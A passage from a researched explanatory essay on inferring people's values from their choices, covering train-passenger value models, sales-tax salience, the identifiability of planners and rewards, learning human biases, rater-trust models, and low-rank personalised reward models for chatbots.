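Suppose the comfort network ignores headway and interchanges and scores each connection as −(minutes + 2 × francs) / 3. Its leads are also 4, 4, 2 and −2. In pair A, the only pair with a comfort comparison, it correctly scores connection 1 higher. Weights of (0, 0, 1) on time, cost and comfort therefore fit all the data as well as the true weights of (1/3, 2/3, 0). The time and cost networks can stay perfectly accurate because the model gives them no weight. The comfort network has become the catch-all value described in the first section.

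The model would still forecast this passenger's choices between similar connections correctly. But a railway that relied on the weights would invest in frequent, direct trains for someone who cares only about speed and price.

A fifth pair could expose the mistake. Suppose connection 1 is again 20 minutes faster and 4 francs more expensive, but has a longer headway and more interchanges. Under the rule, connection 2 is now more comfortable, so a model with all its weight on comfort predicts that the passenger will take connection 2, but the passenger takes connection 1. Asking the passenger about comfort in pair B could also expose the mistake. If the passenger called connection 2 more comfortable because it has fewer interchanges, the comfort network could no longer score connection 1 higher.

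However, the open pairs can't fully explain the Swiss result. If the tiny weights on time and cost have no effect, the model must pick the more comfortable connection in the 72 per cent of pairs where the rule gives an answer. Even if it got every open pair right, it could reach 80.7 per cent only if passengers took the more comfortable connection in at least 73 per cent of the pairs the rule decides. Many passengers probably like frequent, direct trains. In the earlier model with two types of passenger, the first type valued avoiding one interchange and 15 minutes of headway as much as saving 17 minutes of travel, and the second type valued it as much as saving 30 minutes.

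The weight of 0.99 is also hard to interpret because these value comparisons, unlike the graded ratings in the drivers' simulation, don't fix any units. A weight of 0.01 on time could have the same effect as a weight of 1 if the time scores were 100 times as large.

### What the choices add to the groundings

The researchers also tried three other ways of fitting a single group, which show how much the result depends on the priority given to the value comparisons.

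| Method | Choices reproduced | Value comparisons reproduced (time, cost, comfort) | Weights (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundings first, then weights | 75.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% | not reported |
| Together, groundings have priority | 80.7% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Together, priority relaxed | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 |
| One overall score, no values | 96.4% | about 50% or less for each | none |

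The first two methods reproduce the same value comparisons, so the second gains its 5.7 percentage points by fitting what those comparisons leave undetermined. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since the choices could show, for instance, that a second interchange bothers people less than the first, which a comparison of comfort alone would miss. Some of it may come from the learned measure of comfort absorbing the effects of time and fare, and the percentages don't show how much comes from each source.

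The researchers take the 96.4 per cent in the last row as evidence that passengers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. But the model in that row gives all 388 passengers one shared ranking, even though they probably differ a lot and don't always choose consistently. Each passenger also compared different connections, so a flexible network could have memorised many of the answers. The paper doesn't describe a test on choices held back from training, which would show whether it did.

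Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in concept-based models, which first detect named concepts in an image, such as black wings, and then combine them into a prediction, such as the species of a bird. The concepts correspond to the groundings, and the rule for combining them corresponds to the weights. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the wrong combinations of concepts and rule that still give perfect predictions. In one task, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 wrong ways to read the digits if the model is given the rule, and about 100,000 wrong combinations if it also has to learn the rule.

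One of these appears when the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is wrong. A model trained on these pairs scored 0.99 out of 1 on familiar types of pair and 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Labelling the digits during training raised the even–odd score to 0.40, and teaching the model the rule as well raised it to 0.97.

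Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and rule if no wrong combination of the simplest kind also fits. The theorem covers discrete concepts and error-free answers, so it doesn't apply directly to train passengers. They also warn that even complete labels for every concept may not determine the rule when two concepts are strongly correlated, and this warning does apply to the passengers. Similarly, the Shanghai drivers' weights were hard to find because time and fuel tended to rise together.

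Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) explains that training concepts and predictions together encourages leakage, because it rewards storing any information in the concept scores that improves the predictions. It also found leakage when the concepts were trained first, so training them in that order doesn't fully prevent it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage by how much more a learned concept reveals about the final prediction than the true concept does. Applying that measure to comfort would require a true comfort score, which the Swiss data lack.

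*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. The paper's test is whether the model still predicts well when someone replaces its concept scores with the correct ones. For the trains, a researcher could replace the learned comfort scores with passengers' own ratings. If the predictions became much worse, they had probably relied on information in the learned scores that has little to do with comfort.

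### Three groups of passengers

A single set of weights may also fit badly because passengers differ. To find groups, the algorithm assigns each passenger to the group whose weights best reproduce their nine choices, adjusts the weights and the shared groundings, and repeats. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. The table shows results averaged over ten runs with three groups. These runs again reproduced every value comparison.

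| Group | Passengers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | Business trips | Shopping trips | Income compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% | −2% |
| Mostly time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% | +10% |
| Mostly cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% | −9% |
| All | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% | |

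Using three groups instead of one raises the share of choices reproduced from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent, which is about one more correct choice for every three passengers. Some improvement is guaranteed if the single group's weights are still available, because each passenger gets the best of three sets.

The researchers partly chose the number of groups. They allowed up to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12, and the algorithm always used the maximum. They scored each result by dividing how often the weights of the two most similar groups disagree by the share of choices the model gets wrong. For three groups, the score is 0.429 / 0.155 ≈ 2.8. Two groups scored best but reproduced only 81.5 per cent of choices, so the researchers preferred three. The algorithm also rewards disagreement between groups, which may make their weights more extreme than those of real passengers.

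The trip purposes are better evidence that the groups are real, because the algorithm did not use them. About 20 of the 88 passengers in the time group were on business, compared with 8 expected if the groups were unrelated to trip purpose. The evidence about shopping is weaker, because about 6 of the 38 passengers in the cost group were shopping, compared with 3 expected, and most shoppers were in the comfort group. The pattern appeared consistently over the ten runs, but all ten used the same passengers.

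Even a reliable link with trip purpose wouldn't show that business travellers have different values from shoppers. A business traveller's employer may pay for the ticket, or the meeting may start at a fixed time. The same person might choose the cheapest train on Saturday. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose representing a person's value system as dependent on context. The survey recorded only one trip purpose per passenger, so it can't show whether people's weights change from trip to trip.

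The groups also depend on the priority given to the groundings. When the researchers relaxed that priority, the time group disappeared. The largest group, with 166 passengers, divided its weight almost equally between cost and comfort. Another 149 passengers cared mostly about comfort, and 73 cared almost only about cost. The model reproduced more of the choices (86.4 per cent) but only 79 per cent of the cost comparisons. A better fit to the choices can therefore come with a different account of what passengers care about.

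### Whether passengers mean the same thing by comfort

No passenger said which connection was more comfortable. The researchers applied one rule to everyone, so reproducing all the comparisons shows that the networks learned the rule, not that passengers agree with it. Some passengers may find a long journey uncomfortable even on a frequent, direct train. For them, comfort includes travel time, so a comfort score that also reflects some travel time is partly right.

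Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption of a shared grounding by appealing to sociology and moral psychology. They argue that people who grow up in the same society learn from each other what its values mean, then decide individually which values to endorse. They accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and they propose learning a separate grounding for each person in future work.

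Research on ordinary words suggests that the assumption could fail within one culture too. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar things are and which features those things have. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty meanings in the population. People also tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their meaning. Passengers who all say they want comfort may therefore not notice that they want different things.

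Definitions don't remove all disagreement about values either. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of ten values, using definitions and examples. They agreed on 62.4 per cent of the texts, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Because they could pick only one value per text, some may have seen the same two values and disagreed only about which was more prominent. *Whose Values?* (2025) argues that such labels have no single correct answer and should reflect each person's own understanding. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model was better at predicting which values a person would see in a text after it was shown how that person had labelled the sentiment, emotions, arguments and topics of texts.

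People who mean different things by the same value can look as if they weight their values differently, as with the two nurses in the first section. Two passengers might both care only about comfort, but one hates changing trains and the other hates long journeys. A model that defines comfort by headway and interchanges would put the first in the comfort group and the second in the time group.

Researchers could test this by asking each passenger about one value at a time. The most useful questions are those the researchers' rule left open, such as whether a direct train every hour is more comfortable than a train every 15 minutes with one interchange. Questions that vary only the travel time or only the fare would show whether a passenger's idea of comfort includes time or money, as with the driver's idea of sustainability.

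Some questions would have to be repeated, because disagreement between passengers can also come from careless answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates stable differences in how people interpret an item from errors in how they report their view. Suppose 60 per cent of answers call the direct train more comfortable. If 60 per cent of passengers always think so and the rest never do, everyone will give the same answer when asked again. If instead each passenger says so 60 per cent of the time, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent will repeat their answer. When passengers differ consistently, a shared grounding can match at most 60 per cent of the answers to this question, however long the networks train. When each passenger's answers vary, one shared grounding may be adequate.

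Passengers could also say why they chose a connection. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, found that dealing explicitly with inconsistencies between people's choices and their stated motivations improved estimates of their value preferences. A passenger who picks a slow, direct train for comfort provides evidence about how much weight they give comfort and what they mean by it. Someone who picks a fast train with two interchanges for the same stated reason probably means something else by comfort.

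### From single choices to sequences

In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and other researchers extended the method to sequences of decisions. The new algorithm learns shared groundings, groups and weights from comparisons of whole sequences, along with a policy for how a member of each group should act. During learning, people compare sequences that the current policies produce and judge which is better, both on each value and overall. These new comparisons help because scores that fit a fixed set of comparisons can fail on behaviour outside that set.

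They tested it on two simulations. The first was a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, with 15 firefighters and five sets of weights. The second had 28 drivers and 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumpy roads. The table shows results on comparisons held back from training, for the 2025 method, an existing algorithm that learns several goals from preferences, and the new method.

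| Method | Firefighters: overall preferences | Firefighters: professionalism, proximity | Drivers: overall preferences | Drivers: achievement, safety, comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 91.5% | 86%, 86% | 77.1% | 78%, 68%, 63% |
| Existing algorithm | 92.2% | 86%, 92% | 89.0% | 88%, 75%, 65% |
| New method | 96.8% | 97%, 95% | 90.8% | 89%, 88%, 75% |

The 2025 method reproduced most of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies based on its scores performed badly in both simulations. The new method's policies came close to the best available, although on average fewer than half of its firefighter groups had a policy that was exactly optimal for some set of weights.

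The new method usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of drivers, fewer than the number of different weights in each simulation. The researchers suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences, especially for the firefighters. If so, merging those groups makes predictions only slightly worse, but it leaves their individual weights unknown. All firefighters in the simulations also shared one true grounding, as did all drivers, so the simulations could not test what happens when people mean different things by a value.

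## Shoppers who overlook sales tax: a low weight or a mistake

The methods so far mostly assume that people choose the option with the highest total score, apart from some randomness. But people also make systematic mistakes, so how a person turns values into choices is a third unknown, alongside the grounding and the weights. A shopper who seems not to care about a cost may give it a low weight or may have overlooked it. Sales tax in the United States is a good test case, because most stores leave it out of the shelf price and add it at the register.

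### Price tags that include the tax

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. They worked with a supermarket in Northern California, where the sales tax was 7.375 per cent. For three weeks in early 2006, they added a second tag below the price tags of about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories. The new tag showed the price with tax, which shoppers were already paying.

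Weekly sales in the tagged categories fell by an average of 1.30 items per category, while sales of other toiletries in the store rose by 0.84, a relative fall of 2.14. In two similar stores without the new tags, sales in the same categories rose by 0.06 relative to other toiletries. The tags therefore seem to have reduced sales by 2.20 items a week from a base of 29, or 7.6 per cent.

The researchers estimated how much of the tax shoppers normally take into account by comparing this drop with the effect of a price rise. In these categories, a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by about 1.59 per cent. If shoppers had ignored the tax completely, the tags should have reduced sales by 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7 per cent. If they had taken all of it into account, the tags should have had no effect. The share they took into account is therefore 1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35.

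This figure is rough. In another of the researchers' models, the drop is 10.1 per cent, which would make the share 0.14. If sales respond to prices as weakly as some earlier research on similar products found, shoppers ignored the tax altogether. The hundreds of new tags may also have discouraged some people from shopping in the aisle.

Beer consumption provides evidence over a longer period, from 1970 to 2003. Shelf prices include the excise tax on beer but not the sales tax. Using changes in state taxes, Chetty and colleagues estimate that an excise tax increase that makes beer 1 per cent more expensive reduces consumption by 0.84 per cent. An equivalent increase in sales tax reduces it by only 0.03 per cent, or 0.05 per cent after correcting for the higher prices of other goods subject to sales tax. Drinkers therefore seem to take about 0.05/0.84 = 6 per cent of the sales tax into account.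 With fewer controls the share is closer to 40 per cent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but sales tax had the smaller effect in every model.

Ignorance of the tax does not explain these results. Of 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket, three quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly classified seven of eight products as taxed or untaxed. But when students saw a photograph of a shelf with ordinary tags and wrote down what two items would cost at the register, only 18 per cent came within 25 cents of the right total, compared with 75 per cent when the shelf had the new tags.

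### Two explanations of the same purchase

Suppose a shopper thinks a bottle of shampoo is worth $10.50. It costs $10 plus 74 cents in tax, but the shopper acts as if the tax were only 26 cents, or 35 per cent of the actual amount, and buys the shampoo. Demand depends on the share of the tax the shopper notices multiplied by the weight they put on a dollar of tax, so the shopper may have overlooked most of the tax, noticed all of it but given it a low weight, or done some of both.

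| Description | Share of tax noticed | Weight on a tax dollar | What the purchase is worth to the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax money matters less | 100% | 0.35 | Gain of 24 cents |
| Some of both | 50% | 0.70 | Loss of 2 cents |
| Tax goes unnoticed | 35% | 1 | Loss of 24 cents |

A shopper might give tax money a low weight because they approve of what it pays for. The supermarket experiment is evidence against a weight fixed at 0.35, because shoppers who already knew about the tax and minded it less would not have reacted to the new tags. But the weight could depend on the display, perhaps because seeing the tax on the shelf annoys people and makes a dollar of tax matter more to them while the tag is there. Even fixed weights could explain the beer results if drinkers mind paying excise tax more than sales tax. One explanation Chetty and colleagues mention is that people value money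 differently when they buy taxed goods, and they say their data cannot distinguish between the possible explanations.

To decide whether shoppers lose out, they therefore assume that taxes affect people only through what they end up consuming, so the tag itself neither pleases nor annoys anyone. They also assume that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price. Together, these assumptions imply that a dollar paid in tax matters to shoppers as much as a dollar paid to the store. The weight on tax money is then 1 with or without the tags, so the tags must have changed how much of the tax shoppers noticed.

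The assumptions are plausible, since a dollar paid in tax reduces what a shopper can spend on other things by as much as a dollar paid to the store. But they don't follow from the sales figures. Someone could assume instead that people choose best from an ordinary shelf and that the tags cause a mistake by exaggerating their dislike of tax.

Overlooking the tax may not be a mistake. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a person who spends $1,000 on a good and ignores a 10 per cent tax on it might lose only about $5. Some shoppers may reasonably prefer that loss to working out the tax as they shop. In that case, the tax affects them through the effort of calculating it as well as through what they buy, which violates the first assumption.

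### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises the problem by describing a person with a reward, which measures how good each action is for them, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. In the weighted sum, the reward includes both the grounding and the weights. A low weight on tax money is therefore part of the shopper's reward, while a habit of overlooking tax is part of the planner.

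For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. The table shows six pairs of planner and reward that lead to the same purchases from a shelf with ordinary price tags.

| What the shopper wants | How the shopper chooses |
|---|---|
| Shampoo and money, with tax dollars counting in full | Picks the best option but overlooks 65% of the tax |
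| Shampoo and money, with tax dollars counting 35% | Picks the best option |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script |
| To do exactly what they do (1 point for each actual choice, 0 for any other) | Picks the option with the most points |
| To avoid doing what they do (−1 for each actual choice, 0 for any other) | Picks the option with the fewest points |
| To lose money and go without shampoo | Picks the worst option and overlooks 65% of the tax |

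The last pair reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, and the two reversals cancel out, so both pairs predict the same behaviour. But an assistant that tried to give the shopper what they wanted would save them money under the first description and waste it under the last. Without assumptions about the planner, no compromise is safe either, because whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

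Observing the shopper in more stores would not show whether they give sales tax a low weight or overlook it by mistake. In the earlier driving example, watching a less patient driver let an observer rule out some rewards only because the observer knew how both drivers turned rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the planner and reward are still undetermined.

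### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Most of the descriptions in the table seem contrived, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into one that produces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The description of a shopper who wants nothing and follows a script is almost as simple as the behaviour, because it needs only the program for the behaviour and a few more lines. The same is true of the descriptions of shoppers who want to do, or to avoid doing, exactly what they do.

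Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the description most people would accept is more complex than these. It would have to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so behaviour alone may not determine these details.

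This part of the argument is weaker, because the shortest available description can still be complicated. If people do have wants and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might be one that models both the wants and the imperfect pursuit. The script would then be slightly longer, since it has to contain that program. A similar argument would apply to physics, where a "law" could just list everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

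The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it needs only two extra minus signs. Under a standard rule, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about 1,000 times less likely. But program length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language isn't evidence about whether the shopper wants to save money. The reversed pair could be shorter in a language where minimising is the basic operation.

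Taking a program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either. The planner that follows a script doesn't use the reward, so it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the script and the two shoppers who score their own actions, but not a mixture that uses the script in some situations and a tailor-made reward in others.

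### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

The theorem shows that inferring preferences from behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. "A dollar is a dollar" is one such assumption. The logit model of the Swiss train passengers relies on another, that people usually choose the better option, which rules out the reversed pair. The theorem doesn't show that people have no real preferences. It also doesn't prevent anyone from predicting what shoppers will buy, since all the pairs make the same predictions.

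Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house, which only one hand can beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself.

Both explanations of Alice's choice assume that she acts sensibly, so they differ only over what she wants and believes. We could tell them apart by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. We could also look at how she makes the decision. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and it is harder to say what any part of a brain represents.

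How many assumptions are needed is an open question. Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. The optimistic one is that a few labelled examples of biases would teach an algorithm what a bias is, and it could then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. The pessimistic one is that biases and preferences are too similar for a few examples to separate them. For instance, being swayed by an irrelevant number looks formally much like having a taste for something.

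A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since their preferences should affect both equally but many biases do not. We could show shoppers their receipts and ask which purchases they would make again. If many regretted buying the shampoo once they saw the total, that would suggest they had overlooked the tax. We would still be assuming that they judge better at home than in the store.

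### Learning people's mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases instead of assuming a particular one. They simulated 12 agents that moved around small grids, where a few squares gave rewards or penalties. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards.

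To get around the theorem, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. They also assumed either that the rewards on some grids were known or that the agent planned fairly well. When they assumed the agent planned fairly well, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the agent. The table shows the share of the available reward that someone could collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

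| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume good planning with random noise | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with rewards known on some grids | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learn the planner from an arbitrary start | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the agent planned perfectly, the network that started from a perfect planner predicted 64 per cent of the agent's moves on new grids. The network with an arbitrary start predicted 72 per cent but recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

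Learning the planner also gives worse results than knowing it. When the researchers used an exact model of that agent instead of a neural network, the inferred rewards were worth 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86 to 87 per cent for the two successful learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for now, the best approach is to combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases. All their agents were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

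A bias that researchers understand can even help them infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an agent could go for a reward but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which one it prefers. An overly optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Raters who may be wrong

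When several people rate the same options, their answers can also show who is reliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use a Bradley–Terry model in which all raters share one reward R but each has their own level of trust α:

P(rater picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(R(x) − R(y)))

Suppose three raters compare x and y many times. A rater with high trust nearly always picks the better option, one with zero trust picks at random, and one with negative trust tends to pick the worse option.

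| Rater | Picks x | Trust if x is better by 1 | Trust if y is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 73% | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 62% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Carl | 27% | −1 | 1 |

The answers show that Ben is half as sensitive to the difference as Ana and that Carl disagrees with both, but they don't show who is right. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If enough comparisons link the options and the raters, and the largest trust is set to 1 or −1, the data determine the trust levels and, up to the usual added constant, the rewards, except that reversing the sign of every reward and every trust level fits the data equally well. The reversed rewards would lead an assistant to do the opposite of what people want. The model's assumptions rule out every planner in the earlier table except the intended one and its reverse.

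Choosing between these requires a further assumption. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues allows only non-negative trust, which fixes the sign. Hosseini and colleagues assume instead that reliable raters outnumber those who get things backwards. Their algorithm begins by trusting everyone equally, so the majority determines the direction. It found the right direction in all 200 simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, but never with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. When the initial rewards were large and random instead of zero, it found the right direction only 36 per cent of the time, even with three reliable raters.

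The model's other major assumption is that everyone wants the same thing. If three people prefer quiet neighbourhoods and a fourth prefers lively ones, the model may assign negative trust to the fourth, who has made no mistake.

### Choices with a right answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people a task in which the correct weights are known. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds per pair. Participants then said which sequence had the higher average and earned more money for better choices, so every number should have had the same weight.

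The experimenters kept the numbers in each sequence the same but changed how they were paired. A shorter example shows the difference:

| Arrangement | Left | Right | Right's lead in each pair | Right's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar numbers together | 20, 50, 80 | 21, 51, 80 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Different numbers together | 20, 50, 80 | 80, 21, 51 | 60, −29, −29 | 2 |

Participants chose correctly 74 per cent of the time when similar numbers appeared together, but only 52 to 53 per cent of the time otherwise, barely better than guessing. Someone who evaluated each sequence separately and then compared the results would do equally well with either arrangement, even if they misread some numbers. People must therefore have been comparing the numbers within each pair and then combining the comparisons.

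Mezzadri and Woodford tested two explanations for participants' mistakes. One is that people distort the differences when they combine them. For example, someone who only counts how many pairs favor each side will wrongly choose the left in the second row of the table. The other is that people combine the differences correctly on average, but large differences add more random error, as in Shubatt and Yang's model of difficult trade-offs. Distortion alone was the better explanation for most participants, and random error alone was better for about a third. A model with both fit most participants best.

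The distortions also varied between people. Many participants in one half of the group gave large differences slightly too much influence, while those in the other half gave them too little, and some came close to just counting wins. If the numbers had described flats, a researcher could easily have mistaken these errors for tastes. For example, someone who gave large differences too little influence would seem not to care much about a lot of extra space. Assuming participants wanted the money, we know these were errors here because every extra point was worth the same amount.

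The experiment cannot fully separate mistakes in judging each pair from mistakes in adding up the results. Random error could enter at either stage, and the models' predictions depend only on the total. Using a person's errors in this task to correct their choices between flats would also require Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan the same way in both situations. That is doubtful because the numbers in the task flash by in seconds, while choosing a flat may take weeks.

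## People who rate chatbot answers

In most cases so far, the researcher began with a list of values or options described by a few attributes. Companies that train chatbots often have neither. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a neural network called a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well.

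A standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula and gives each answer one score for all raters. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), this collapses the raters' different preferences into a generic one. Some newer models instead score answers separately for each rater, by weighting a few hidden values that all raters share. Nobody specifies or names these values in advance, so the model has to infer both the values and each rater's weights from the raters' choices.

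### A score for each rater

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call their version low-rank reward modelling. They start from an existing reward model that turns each question and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Rater u's score for an answer is then

r_u = e · V · w_u.

Here e is the embedding, w_u is the list of the rater's weights, and V is a table of numbers with one column for each hidden value. Multiplying e by a column gives the answer's score on that value, so V is the grounding. The formula is the weighted sum from the first section, with both V and w_u unknown.

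"Low-rank" means the number of hidden values, K, is small. If K is 5, describing a new rater takes five weights instead of 4,096 coefficients, so a few comparisons may be enough. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the rater's weights. It needs only 10 to 20 questions per person. In a test with real users, its personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time.

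### Why the hidden values are not unique

Let R be any invertible K × K table. In other words, R mixes K scores in a way that another table, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace V by VR and every rater's weights w_u by R⁻¹w_u. The new score is

e · (VR) · (R⁻¹w_u) = e · V · (RR⁻¹) · w_u = e · V · w_u,

because RR⁻¹ leaves everything as it was. Every rater's score for every answer is the same as before, so every predicted choice is too. If R only multiplies each value by its own number, this is the change of units from the first section. Any other R, apart from one that just reorders the values, mixes them together.

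In the driving example, a new road separated time from fuel because the competing descriptions made different predictions about it. Here the descriptions make the same predictions about every possible answer, so new answers or new raters can't show which description is right as long as the weights are unrestricted.

The choices determine each rater's total reward, in units of that rater's noise and up to a constant for each question. If the answers vary enough, and the raters differ enough to need all K values, the choices also determine the span of V, which is the set of all preferences that someone could form by mixing the hidden values. Different sets of values can have the same span, just as we can describe any walk across a field by its steps north and east or by its steps north-east and south-east. A researcher can therefore work out how often two raters would agree, but not which values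 they agree about.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this ambiguity during training, when the weights or the value scores tended to become very large. They added a penalty on large weights, which limits the scale but cannot rule out rotations, because rotating a weight vector does not change its length.

The weights would be much easier to find if V were known. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, prove that noisy comparisons are then enough to estimate the weights, provided the options differ in enough ways. The error halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The paper also aims to learn the objectives, but the theorem takes each option's score on each objective as given.

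### Two raters and several pairs of values

Suppose that Maria cares only about brevity (v₁) and Tom only about warmth (v₂), so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They compare two answers:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₁ + v₂ | v₁ − v₂ | Maria's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing the values v₁ and v₂ with v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ gives the same totals if Maria's weights are (½, ½) and Tom's are (½, −½). Answer 1 has new values of 4 and 2, so Maria's total is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and Tom's is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. Under both descriptions, Maria has an 88 per cent chance of picking answer 1, and Tom has a 73 per cent chance of picking answer 2.

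In the first description, Maria and Tom share no values. In the second, both like answers that are brief and warm, and they disagree only about brevity at the expense of warmth. The average of their totals is ½(v₁ + v₂) under both descriptions, but we cannot tell from their choices whether either of them values that combination in itself.

LoRe excludes the second description, because it requires weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Other mixtures remain possible if the raters are less extreme. Suppose the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) for one rater and (0.3, 0.7) for another. All four rows of this table fit their choices:

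| First hidden value | Second hidden value | First rater's weights | Second rater's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7v₁ + 0.3v₂ | 0.3v₁ + 0.7v₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂ | 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂ | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.83) |
| v₁ | v₂ | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 1.2v₁ − 0.2v₂ | −0.2v₁ + 1.2v₂ | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.64) |

In the second row, for example, the first rater's exact weights are 5/6 and 1/6, which give the correct weight on v₁, since 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. The same two people can therefore look single-minded or fairly balanced, depending on which hidden values the model happens to find.

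### When the hidden values can be found

*Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali and Gillis, 2020) studies the same mathematical problem in other fields. For example, one pixel of a satellite image may combine light from several materials, such as water, grass and soil. An analyst wants to know what each material looks like and how much of it each pixel contains. The materials correspond to the hidden values, and the pixels correspond to the raters.

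With three hidden values, we can draw each rater as a point in a triangle whose corners are the values. A rater near a corner gives most of the weight to that corner's value. Any larger triangle around the same points fits equally well, as in the last row of the table above, so a unique solution requires further conditions.

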